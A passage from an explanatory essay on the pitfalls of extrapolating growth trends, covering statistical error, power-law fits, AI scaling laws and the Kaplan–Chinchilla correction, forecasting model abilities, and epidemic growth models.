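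The choice of start date also affects forecasts of AI progress. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019 for the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, and possibly four months in 2024. Over the next two years, the first rate implies growth by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of 64. A later start can be better if growth has sped up, since the older points then reflect a rate that no longer holds. But it also leaves fewer points over a shorter period, which widens the forecast range.

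### Errors that persist

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a reading above the line this year does not make another one more likely next year. This is reasonable for measurement errors but often wrong for events that affect growth itself. A company that loses a large customer starts the next year from a lower level, and its revenue does not automatically return to the old trend line.

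Economists call a trend deterministic if the readings scatter around a fixed line, and stochastic if each shock shifts the level from which later growth starts. In the economist Clements's comparison, which assumes the forecaster already knows the parameters, the error variance grows in proportion to the forecast distance for a stochastic trend but stays bounded for a deterministic one. According to teaching notes from SMU, most economists consider the forecast ranges from deterministic trends "too optimistic", especially for distant forecasts.

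The simplest stochastic trend grows by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock that never fades. If σ is now the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of a forecast h years ahead is

σ²·[h + h²/(n − 1)].

The first term accounts for the h shocks still to come, and the second for the error in estimating average growth from n − 1 yearly changes. With shocks of 0.3 doublings, the seven-year range from twelve points extends a factor of 4.8 above and below the central forecast, compared with a factor of 2 for the fixed line. With only four points, the factor is 75.

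The fit gives little warning. A straight line through twelve points of this kind typically leaves a scatter of about 0.29 doublings, almost the same as in the original example, because the fitted slope shifts to follow the shocks. A forecaster who looks only at the size of the scatter will report a factor of 2. The order of the misses is more informative, since persistent errors tend to produce several points in a row above the line and then several below it. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* shows how to test for such patterns, and includes an example in which the correlation is statistically significant but too small to affect the forecast noticeably. Such tests are of little use with four points. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and deterministic trends* recommends stochastic trends for long-range forecasts, because a fixed trend assumes that the slope will never change.

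Cumulative totals, such as all units sold to date, create the same problem because each total contains all the earlier ones. Clauset and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. One common method of fitting a line to cumulative figures gave an exponent of 2.570 with a stated error of 0.006, so the estimate was off by more than ten times the stated error.

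### Power laws over a narrow range

The exponential looked like a power law in the boy's first year because his age since conception only rose from 9 to 21 months. Over so short a range, most smooth curves are nearly straight on logarithmic axes. One rule of thumb is to propose a power law only when the data form a roughly straight line over at least a factor of 100 on both axes. The boy's age spans a factor of 2.3 and his weight a factor of less than 8.

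Clauset and colleagues studied how well data can distinguish a power law from its rivals. They looked at distributions, which describe how often values of each size occur, rather than growth over time, but analysts had been using the same straight-line test on them. They drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, and a formal test could not reject the power law for any of them at that sample size.

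Their test has two stages. First, the analyst fits a power law, simulates many data sets from it, and checks whether the real data lie unusually far from their fitted curve, compared with how far the simulated sets lie from theirs. If the power law passes, the analyst compares how probable the data are under it and under each rival curve, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the test doesn't show which curve fits better.

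They applied the method to 24 data sets for which others had proposed power laws, including city populations, earthquakes and book sales. Seventeen passed the first stage. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, was a convincing power law that fit clearly better than the alternatives. They could rule out the log-normal in only one of the 24. An article in *Science* later cited this work for the claim that the "overwhelming majority" of reported power laws had failed testing, a reading that the blog post *Rah Power Laws* disputes. The objection is right if we count the data sets that passed the first stage, though passing it only means that a power law is possible.

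When no curve fits the data clearly better than the others, extrapolation is as risky as it was from the boy's first two weighings. Clauset and colleagues give the example of predicting very large earthquakes or meteor impacts.

### Trends that people notice because they are fast

The formula also assumes that the forecaster chose the trend without looking at its slope. In practice, people write about a quantity because it has just grown quickly. Some of that speed is usually luck that will not continue.

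If a hundred quantities all double every two years, and each has four yearly readings with a scatter of 0.3 doublings, the standard error of each fitted slope is 0.3/√5, or 0.13 doublings per year. The steepest slope will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high, so that quantity will appear to double every 14 months. A forecaster who picks it and extends its line seven years past the last reading will overshoot by a factor of about 7. With twelve yearly readings, the overshoot is a factor of 1.7.

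Real quantities do grow at different rates, so part of a fast-growing quantity's lead is genuine. If the true rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ around a common average, the share of the lead that a forecaster should expect to last is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error of the fitted slope. With τ at 0.1 doublings per year, this share is 36% for four readings and 94% for twelve. The remedy for a short record is to move the estimated growth rate a long way towards the average for similar quantities. The same bias affects a forecaster who studies a single quantity but starts the record at the moment when growth took off.

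### Checks that anyone can run

A forecaster can detect many of these faults with a spreadsheet. One check is to hold out the latest points, fit the curve to the rest, and compare its predictions with what happened. The boy weighed 7, 14, 17, 20 and 23 lb at three-month intervals from birth. An exponential fitted to the first three weights predicts 29 lb at nine months and 45 lb at twelve, which is almost twice his actual weight only six months after the last fitted point.

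Hold-out tests can also check a forecast's stated ranges. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) simulated 10,000 series, fitted forecasting models to 90 points of each and held back ten to see how often they fell within the ranges. It explains that standard ranges usually cover only random errors and leave out uncertainty about the model's parameters. With a long record, a forecaster can repeat the test from many dates and base the range at each forecast distance on the past errors at that distance. Researchers have also applied this method to technologies. A hold-out test is informative only up to the distance it covers, so holding back the boy's last six months tests a six-month forecast but does little to support one for his tenth birthday.

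If the parent fits an exponential to all five weighings, the doubling time is 7.6 months and the forecast weight at age ten is about 490,000 lb. Leaving out the birth weight gives 12.6 months and about 8,900 lb, and starting at six months gives 13.8 months and about 5,300 lb. The doubling time lengthens steadily as the start date moves later, which suggests that growth is not exponential, because chance errors would make it rise and fall instead.

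The forecaster should also compare the forecasts of rival curves, as with the damping functions earlier. This matters a great deal for the model of AI progress that METR (2026) describes, because the model's results depend heavily on how much faster than exponentially the length of tasks will grow, and there is little data on that.

Finally, the forecaster should report the range along with the central figure. A forecaster with four yearly points who reports only a 128-fold increase in seven years omits that the same fit allows anything from less than a fourfold increase to more than a 4,000-fold one.

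## Predicting large AI models from small ones

Before AI developers pay for a large model, they train many small ones in the same way, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the large model's performance. The curve plots performance against size or computing power instead of time. Developers can therefore choose where to put their points and spread them over a factor of a thousand or a million, while the boy's parent has to wait for him to grow.

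### How developers make a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted relation between an AI model's error and its size, training data or computing power. The error is called the loss, and for a language model it measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and averages these values over a whole test text. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that it gave 1% has a loss of 4.6.

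The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink as power laws. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no model can predict every word that people write.

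The developer trains small models with many combinations of N and D and records the final loss of each. Software then fits E, A, B, α and β to these results, and the developer enters the N and D of the planned model to predict its loss. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. The developer can use the same formula to find which choice gives the lower loss.

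The best-known constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for a 2022 paper:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

They used their results to design a model called Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much data, using a similar amount of computing power.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
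|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total, with the floor of 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

According to the formula, Chinchilla's smaller size should hurt it slightly, and its extra data should help it more. Chinchilla did beat Gopher, both on loss and on a wide range of tasks.

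### Why the floor matters

A forecaster who leaves out the floor can predict well near the measured runs and very badly far from them. Suppose the true loss is 1 + x^(−0.5), where x is computing power as a multiple of the smallest run. The developer has two runs, at x = 1 and x = 10, and fits a pure power law through them, which gives an exponent of −0.18.

| Computing power x | True loss | Pure power law |
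|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.375 |

The power law drops below the true floor before x reaches 100. Between the two runs, however, the curves differ by at most about 4%, so a third run in that range might not reveal the mistake.

A third run at x = 100 would reveal it. If the developer also fits a floor, three exact readings give the correct value, 1.00. If the last reading is 1% too high or too low, the fitted floor is 1.02 or 0.98. Exact readings at x = 1, 2 and 4 also give 1.00, but the same 1% error then moves the floor to 1.15 or 0.79. The floor of a scaling law is much easier to estimate than the ceiling of a logistic curve, which has almost no effect on early growth. The floor bends the curve from the start, and a developer can measure the bend with runs over a wide range of x.

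The first widely used scaling law for language models, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, set no minimum for the loss. They wrote that the trend would have to level off at some point, but their runs did not show where. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* compares their law with the one from 2022. It gives the older law as 26.387/C^0.05, where C is the number of training operations. At 10^21 operations, the older law predicts a loss of 2.35, and the 2022 law, with the best split between model size and data, predicts 2.33. At 10^30 operations, the predictions are 0.83 and 1.72. The two teams trained on different text, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the older curve keeps falling at the same proportional rate while the newer one has almost levelled off.

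### The 2020 law and its correction

The costly disagreement was over how to split computing power, C, between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. OpenAI followed that advice with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about C^0.5, and recommended roughly twenty tokens per parameter. With a thousand times the computing power, the best model under the 2020 law is 155 times as large and uses 6.5 times the data, while under the 2022 law both grow by a factor of about 32.

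The learning-rate schedule turned out not to be the main cause of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 results, although Hoffmann and colleagues suspected it and it became the usual explanation. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. If a team takes readings partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high and the loss looks worse than it would after a complete short run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 law and then removed possible causes of the difference one by one. They could obtain the 2022 result without any decay in the learning rate.

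They traced the gap to three other causes. Kaplan's team had left the model's last layer out of its count of operations, an omission that matters most in small models. It had used the same long warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, for models of every size, so the warm-up took up too much of the short runs. It had also not tuned the training settings separately for each scale. With all three corrected, the results closely matched Hoffmann's.

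Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show how the counting alone could produce a wrong exponent. Kaplan's team counted only parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that translate tokens into numbers. As a network gets wider, its embeddings grow in proportion to the width, and the rest grows roughly with the width cubed. If N is the number of other parameters, the total is therefore about

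N + 47,491·N^(1/3).

When N, the number of parameters outside the embeddings, is a million, the embeddings add 4.7 million more and make up most of the model. When N is a billion, they add 47 million, less than 5% of the total. Pearce and Song derive the exponent that relates the best N to compute. It is β/(α/3 + β) for very small models and β/(α + β) for very large ones. With Hoffmann's published constants, the exponent falls from 0.71 to 0.45 as models grow.

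So there was no single exponent. Pearce and Song simulated models that obeyed Hoffmann's law, over the range of sizes Kaplan's team had used, from about 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they counted the parameters Kaplan's way, they got a power law with an exponent close to 0.73. The data followed a slight curve that looked straight on logarithmic axes, so extending the straight line gave wrong predictions. Pearce and Song's own training experiments used models with at most 5 million parameters. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much computing power and reached compatible conclusions.

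The 2022 paper needed correcting too. One of its three methods for estimating the best split was to fit the formula above. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not fit the data well, and they implied a ratio well above the twenty tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. Their stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken hundreds of thousands of training runs. The new constants, which give an exponent of 0.51 for model size, agree with the 2022 paper's other two methods, so the practical advice did not change.

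The estimated floor, though, rose from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor with the old constants and 0.16 above it with the new ones. The two fits apply the same formula to the same runs but give quite different estimates of how much further loss could fall.

The error in the 2020 paper became news in mid-2026. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a blog post, discusses a viral article on Chinese social media which claimed that a "bug" in the paper had misdirected the industry for two years and wasted a trillion dollars of computing. The word "bug" came from Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI. Almeida admitted to missing the problem too, and asked only for a corrective note on the original paper. The blog post argues that any team working under the conditions of 2020 would have found the same biased curve.

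That defence is fair to the people involved, but the error was real, and the computing power it wasted can be estimated. Hoffmann's published formula implies that OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the computing power by training a smaller model on more data. Epoch AI's constants put the figure at about three-fifths. The waste was large for one model under either estimate, but far less than a trillion dollars.

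Researchers have since found smaller biases. In one standard method, they train models of several sizes on the same budget, fit a parabola to the losses, and take the size at its lowest point as the best. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this gives slightly wrong answers even on noiseless simulated data, because the true curve is not a parabola. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the error would make the model too small and waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

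Developers no longer follow the 2022 ratio closely. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model costs less to run for millions of users. Hoffmann's law covers only how to get the lowest loss from a given training budget, and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards.

### Forecasting GPT-4 from much smaller runs

While the split between size and data was in dispute, OpenAI made a forecast that worked. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law plus a floor,

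L = a·C^b + c,

to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the large run, and the final loss fell on the curve.

Loss changes slowly with compute, even over a factor of 10,000, which is more than thirteen doublings. By Hoffmann's formula, going from 10^21 to 10^25 operations lowers the loss from 2.33 to 1.85, or by about a fifth. Thirteen doublings of the boy's weight, by contrast, would take him from 7 lb to 57,000 lb. A small error in the fitted exponent also matters less here. Over a factor of 10,000, an error of 0.01 changes the part of the loss above the floor by less than 10%.

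OpenAI had other advantages over the parent. It trained the small models with the same method as the large one, included a floor in its curve, and predicted an average over many tokens, in which chance errors largely cancel. It also chose which forecast to publish. Developers have little reason to announce runs that missed their forecasts, so one published success is better evidence that such forecasts can come true than of how often they do.

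*Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula by fitting it to part of a large collection of existing runs and predicting the rest. The formula had an R² of 0.995, yet its errors were about three times as large on the farthest predictions as within the fitted range. Fitting it to a sparser selection of runs quadrupled the errors on the farthest predictions. The paper's own formula, in which size and data interact, was barely better on those predictions with the full set of runs, but with the sparser set its error was less than a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's. A slightly wrong formula can therefore be adequate if a developer has plenty of well-spread runs.

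### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

Scaling laws are much more reliable for forecasting a model's loss than for forecasting what most users care about, such as whether the model can fix a program or answer a medical question.

One reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model must get fifty tokens in a row right to complete a task, and it has the same chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of completing the task |
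|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 61% |

Loss falls steadily down the table, while the task score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who tested only the weaker models would see repeated failures and no trend to extend. Loss doesn't jump this way because every token earns partial credit, and because averaging over many kinds of text mostly hides a sudden gain on one of them.

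A model can get better at predicting the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still start getting the question wrong, because its score depends on whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%, and that of a tempting wrong answer from 20% to 45%. The model will now choose the wrong answer.

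Some trends reverse as models grow. The GPT-4 report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, apparently because they judged bets by their results. Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, so extending the earlier decline would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Caballero and colleagues (2023) use the term broken scaling law for a curve whose slope changes at one or more points, so that a fit to one stretch cannot predict the next.

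The same report describes a partly successful attempt to predict abilities. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a standard set. It grouped the problems by difficulty, and its predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

To find out how common the failures are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to earlier experiments on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's score followed the curve

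y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts a test text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered too widely to be useful, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one training corpus appeared better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used. On one, a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second, which had set up the test differently.

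The 39% figure comes from small models, so readers should not treat it as a fixed rate. The second project's models had at most a billion parameters, and many tasks are too hard for models of that size to show any trend. On one yes-or-no test, the trend seemed to be missing only because those models covered a narrow range of losses. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

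Early evidence suggests that a model's later scores can be predicted from its earlier results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming any form of curve. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for fitted logistic curves. Even the larger error would be good enough for many purposes, though an average can hide a large error on the task of interest. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls scaling laws for task scores much noisier than those for loss, and makes a less ambitious forecast. Because developers adapt similar models with very different degrees of success, it estimates the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount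 of training.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A scaling law for pretraining does not cover this second stage, which has become the largest source of the gap between loss and ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

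Both comparisons come from Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling law and now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as the only basis for a limit on AI development, because developers could stay within the limit and still improve their models through reinforcement learning.

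### Diminishing returns and announced walls

Since about 2024, commentators have repeatedly said that scaling has hit a wall. To judge such a claim, we need to know how much improvement the scaling law predicted, and it predicted that each extra unit of computing power would bring less improvement than the last.

| Training operations | Loss above the floor, by Hoffmann's formula | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
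|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.64 | – |
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 10^23 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

With these constants, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much computing power, or about 50 times with Epoch AI's. The law therefore predicts only a small improvement when a developer spends ten times as much on a model. Pretraining would fall short of the scaling law only if the loss of a well-run large model ended up clearly above the curve.

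Even if the scaling law holds, pessimists can object that it predicts too little. *AI scaling myths* argues that people misread the predictability of scaling, because loss improves predictably but abilities may not improve with it. It also mentions signs that developers are running out of high-quality text, and says there is virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence. By contrast, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that developers can keep making progress despite diminishing returns if they keep getting more useful training out of each unit of hardware and energy.

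Other announcements did say the law had failed. In November 2024, a commentary on OODA Loop declared that a "great scaling retrenchment" had begun, because unreleased large models were weaker than the laws had predicted. After OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, a personal note titled *GPT-4.5* called it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. The model cost users ten to fifteen times as much per token as GPT-4o, and many found it disappointing. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (10 November 2026) wrote that Stanford's long-running study of AI had also concluded that scaling was hitting limits.

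Twelve days later OpenAI published the losses of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), giving them as log-perplexity, another name for the average loss described above. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

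These figures make the announcements of 2024 and 2025 look partly right. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 differed little in loss from GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Pretraining at OpenAI had stalled, and progress came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. People who concluded that AI models would stop improving were wrong, first because those later stages worked so well and then because pretraining picked up again. GPT-4.5, which its critics took as proof of failure, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

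The stall does not show that the scaling law broke down, either. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then recovered by solving its technical problems, applying two years of accumulated research at once, and using computing power that had become available in the meantime. If that is right, the models left the trend because OpenAI had not trained the larger models that the trend assumed. gw presents this as the simple explanation that others have to improve on, not as established fact.

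The recovery is equally weak evidence for the scaling law. Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. That axis shows dates instead, so readers cannot tell whether loss fell because OpenAI used more computing power, as a scaling law would predict, or because it used better data and methods, which change the law's constants.

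Better data and methods can improve models a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on fairly easy tasks, since loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. At 10^19 operations, the better data improved models as much as using 12 times the computing power would have, and the better designs as much as using 3.7 times. A scaling law fitted with the data and designs of 2019 would therefore have been far too pessimistic about 2025, even if it had been exactly right about larger models of the 2019 kind. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and many of them far less,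 so computing power alone evidently does not explain how good these models are.

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI's sample of test code is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Anthropic published its own losses in December 2026, measured on different data, and they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that broader measures of capability show no break at that time. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long chains of output tokens to work through a problem, and that gains in this skill kept raising capability scores while loss barely moved.

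The newest data cannot show how far scaling laws hold at the largest sizes, because the public record does not combine loss, computing power and a fixed training method for the leading models. They do provide a new trend that people will want to extend. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, that would take five or six months at the rate since February 2026, and about three to four years at the earlier rate. The faster rate rests on less than a year of data. It also cannot last, since at 0.156 a year log-perplexity would reach zero in about five years, and at zero a model would predict every token of OpenAI's code with certainty. The curve has to flatten somewhere above zero, but *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the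 height of that floor among the unknowns.

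## What causes and known limits add to the data

Nobody knows how low OpenAI's loss can go, so anyone who extends that curve has to guess where it will flatten. A parent predicting a baby boy's weight has much more evidence, because billions of people have already grown up. The forecast can start from how they grew instead of from his two weighings.

### A chart made from other children

Paediatricians plot a child's weight on a growth chart compiled from the weights of a large sample of children. The middle line shows the weight that half the children of each age exceed, and the outer lines mark the lightest and heaviest few per cent. To forecast the boy's weight, the doctor finds the line closest to his present weight and follows it to the later age. Most ten-year-old boys weigh between about 55 and 100 lb. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, while the four curves through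 the boy's weighings differed by a factor of about a hundred billion.

The earlier children are a reference class, a set of past cases of the same kind whose outcomes help predict a new one. Most of the forecast comes from this class, and the boy's own weights only indicate whether he is likely to end up in the upper or lower part of the range of their outcomes.

A reference class is useful only if the new case belongs in it, and knowing the causes of growth helps to decide whether it does. Hormones control a child's growth, and by the end of puberty they have closed the zones near the ends of the bones where the bones lengthen. A healthy boy has the same hormones as other children, so he should stop growing too. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was outside the usual class because his pituitary gland made far too much growth hormone. He kept growing until he died at 22, but he still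 never reached 500 lb.

Food also sets a limit, but a much looser one. To double every three months, a body has to add about 0.76% of its weight each day. Just before his tenth birthday, the boy in the joke would be gaining some 58 billion lb a day, roughly the weight of all the crops that the world's farmers harvest in a day, so 7.7 trillion lb is impossible. But a million-pound boy would need less than four metric tons of new tissue a day, which the world's farms could easily supply, so it takes the growth chart to rule him out.

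### Why epidemics start out nearly exponential

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. If R is 2 and almost everyone is still susceptible, 100 cases lead to 200, and those lead to 400. *Characterizing the reproduction number of epidemics with early sub-exponential growth dynamics* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2016) estimated an R of 1.67 for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, with an average of three days from one infection to the next, which gives a doubling time of about four days. If cases kept doubling at that rate from a single case, they would exceed the population of a city of half a million after 19 doublings, or eleven weeks. Exponential growth must therefore end by then, and we can know this without fitting a ceiling to the case counts.

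Growth in new cases should end before everyone in the city has caught the disease, because patients increasingly meet people who have already had it. In the SIR model, R, the average number of people each patient infects, falls in proportion to the share of people still susceptible. An R of 1.67 drops to 1 once 40% of the city has caught the disease, and new cases then stop rising. The city's population can't be estimated from the early case counts, but a census provides it.

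Even so, this limit can be far above the real outcome. Chowell and colleagues estimated a median R of about 1.5 across the West African districts that had Ebola in 2014. By the same reasoning, new cases would have kept rising until nearly a third of the population had caught the virus, but the epidemic ended with less than 1% of the population registered as cases. They also cite a review of the Ebola forecasts, most of which assumed early exponential growth and substantially overestimated the size of the epidemic.

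### Epidemics that slow down early

Growth in many outbreaks falls below exponential long before the disease runs short of people to infect. To measure this, Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, fitted the equation

dC/dt = r·C^p

to the first three to five generations of infection in 20 outbreaks. C is the total number of cases so far, r sets the speed, and p is a number from 0 to 1. With p = 1 growth is exponential, and with p = 0 the number of new cases is the same every day. In between, the total eventually follows a power law in time, and each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The power law through the boy's two weighings belongs to this family, with a p of about 0.59.

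| Outbreak | Estimate of p | 95% range | Each doubling takes longer than the last by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 0.98 | 0.91–1.0 | 1% |
| Smallpox, Khulna (Bangladesh), 1972 | 0.95 | 0.85–1.0 | 4% |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 0.86 | 0.68–1.0 | 10% |
| AIDS, New York City, 1982–2002 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.58 | 35% |
| Measles, London, 1948 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.55 | 40% |
| HIV/AIDS, Japan, 1985–2012 | 0.50 | 0.47–0.54 | 41% |
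| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 0.42 | 0.27–0.58 | 49% |
| Ebola, 13 outbreaks | 0.14 to 0.97 | varies | 2% to 82% |

The average p was 0.61. In 13 of the 20 outbreaks the whole 95% range lay below 1, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the slowing. Chowell and colleagues later found a median of 0.57 in 21 outbreaks, and reported that the generalized model consistently fitted better than the exponential, even where p was only slightly below 1. That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the exponential is the special case p = 1, so the generalized model can never fit worse. The outbreaks were also a convenience sample, and most were Ebola.

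The size of p affects forecasts far more than it affects the fit. Suppose an outbreak grows from 10 cases to 20 in its first week.

| Weeks | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| 4 | 160 | 125 | 78 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 2,240 | 360 |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 73,000 | 1,480 |

After two weeks, a health official could hardly tell p = 1 from p = 0.9, but by week 20 the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100.

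Several things can lower p, including overlapping circles of friends and changes in behaviour, which also keep epidemics from following a logistic curve. Chowell and colleagues simulated both, along with uneven mixing between groups, and each produced slower than exponential growth. They warn that it is hard to tell from real case counts alone which cause is at work.

Viboud and colleagues suggest that slow growth is more common in diseases that do not spread through the air. Influenza and Ebola broadly fit that pattern, but measles, which spreads through the air very efficiently, had a p of only 0.51 in London. Ebola case numbers stayed nearly constant in one district of Liberia and grew almost exponentially in another. So a reference class of outbreaks of the same disease, in the same country and year, can still leave a very wide range of forecasts, because such outbreaks vary much more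 than human babies do.

### Covid-19 as a warning and as a curve

In early 2020, a doubling time for COVID-19 measured over a week or two was enough to justify alarm. The virus was spreading from person to person, and it was new, so nearly everyone was susceptible. Deaths also lag behind infections. If deaths double every three days and follow infection by about three weeks, infections have doubled about seven times since the people now dying caught the virus. Ten deaths so far would then imply a total of about 1,300 among people already infected, even if all transmission stopped today. This warning requires forecasting only three weeks ahead, without estimating the final toll. The United States alone later recorded more than a million deaths.

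Forecasting the rest of the curve was much harder. Marsland and Mehta (2020), in *Data-driven modeling reveals a universal dynamic underlying the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied deaths in countries and US states that had adopted social distancing. Deaths grew exponentially for about ten days after the fifth death, followed a power law for roughly three weeks, then levelled off. An S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution fitted all three stages. When Marsland and Mehta divided each place's deaths by its fitted final toll and adjusted the time axis, the curves nearly coincided.

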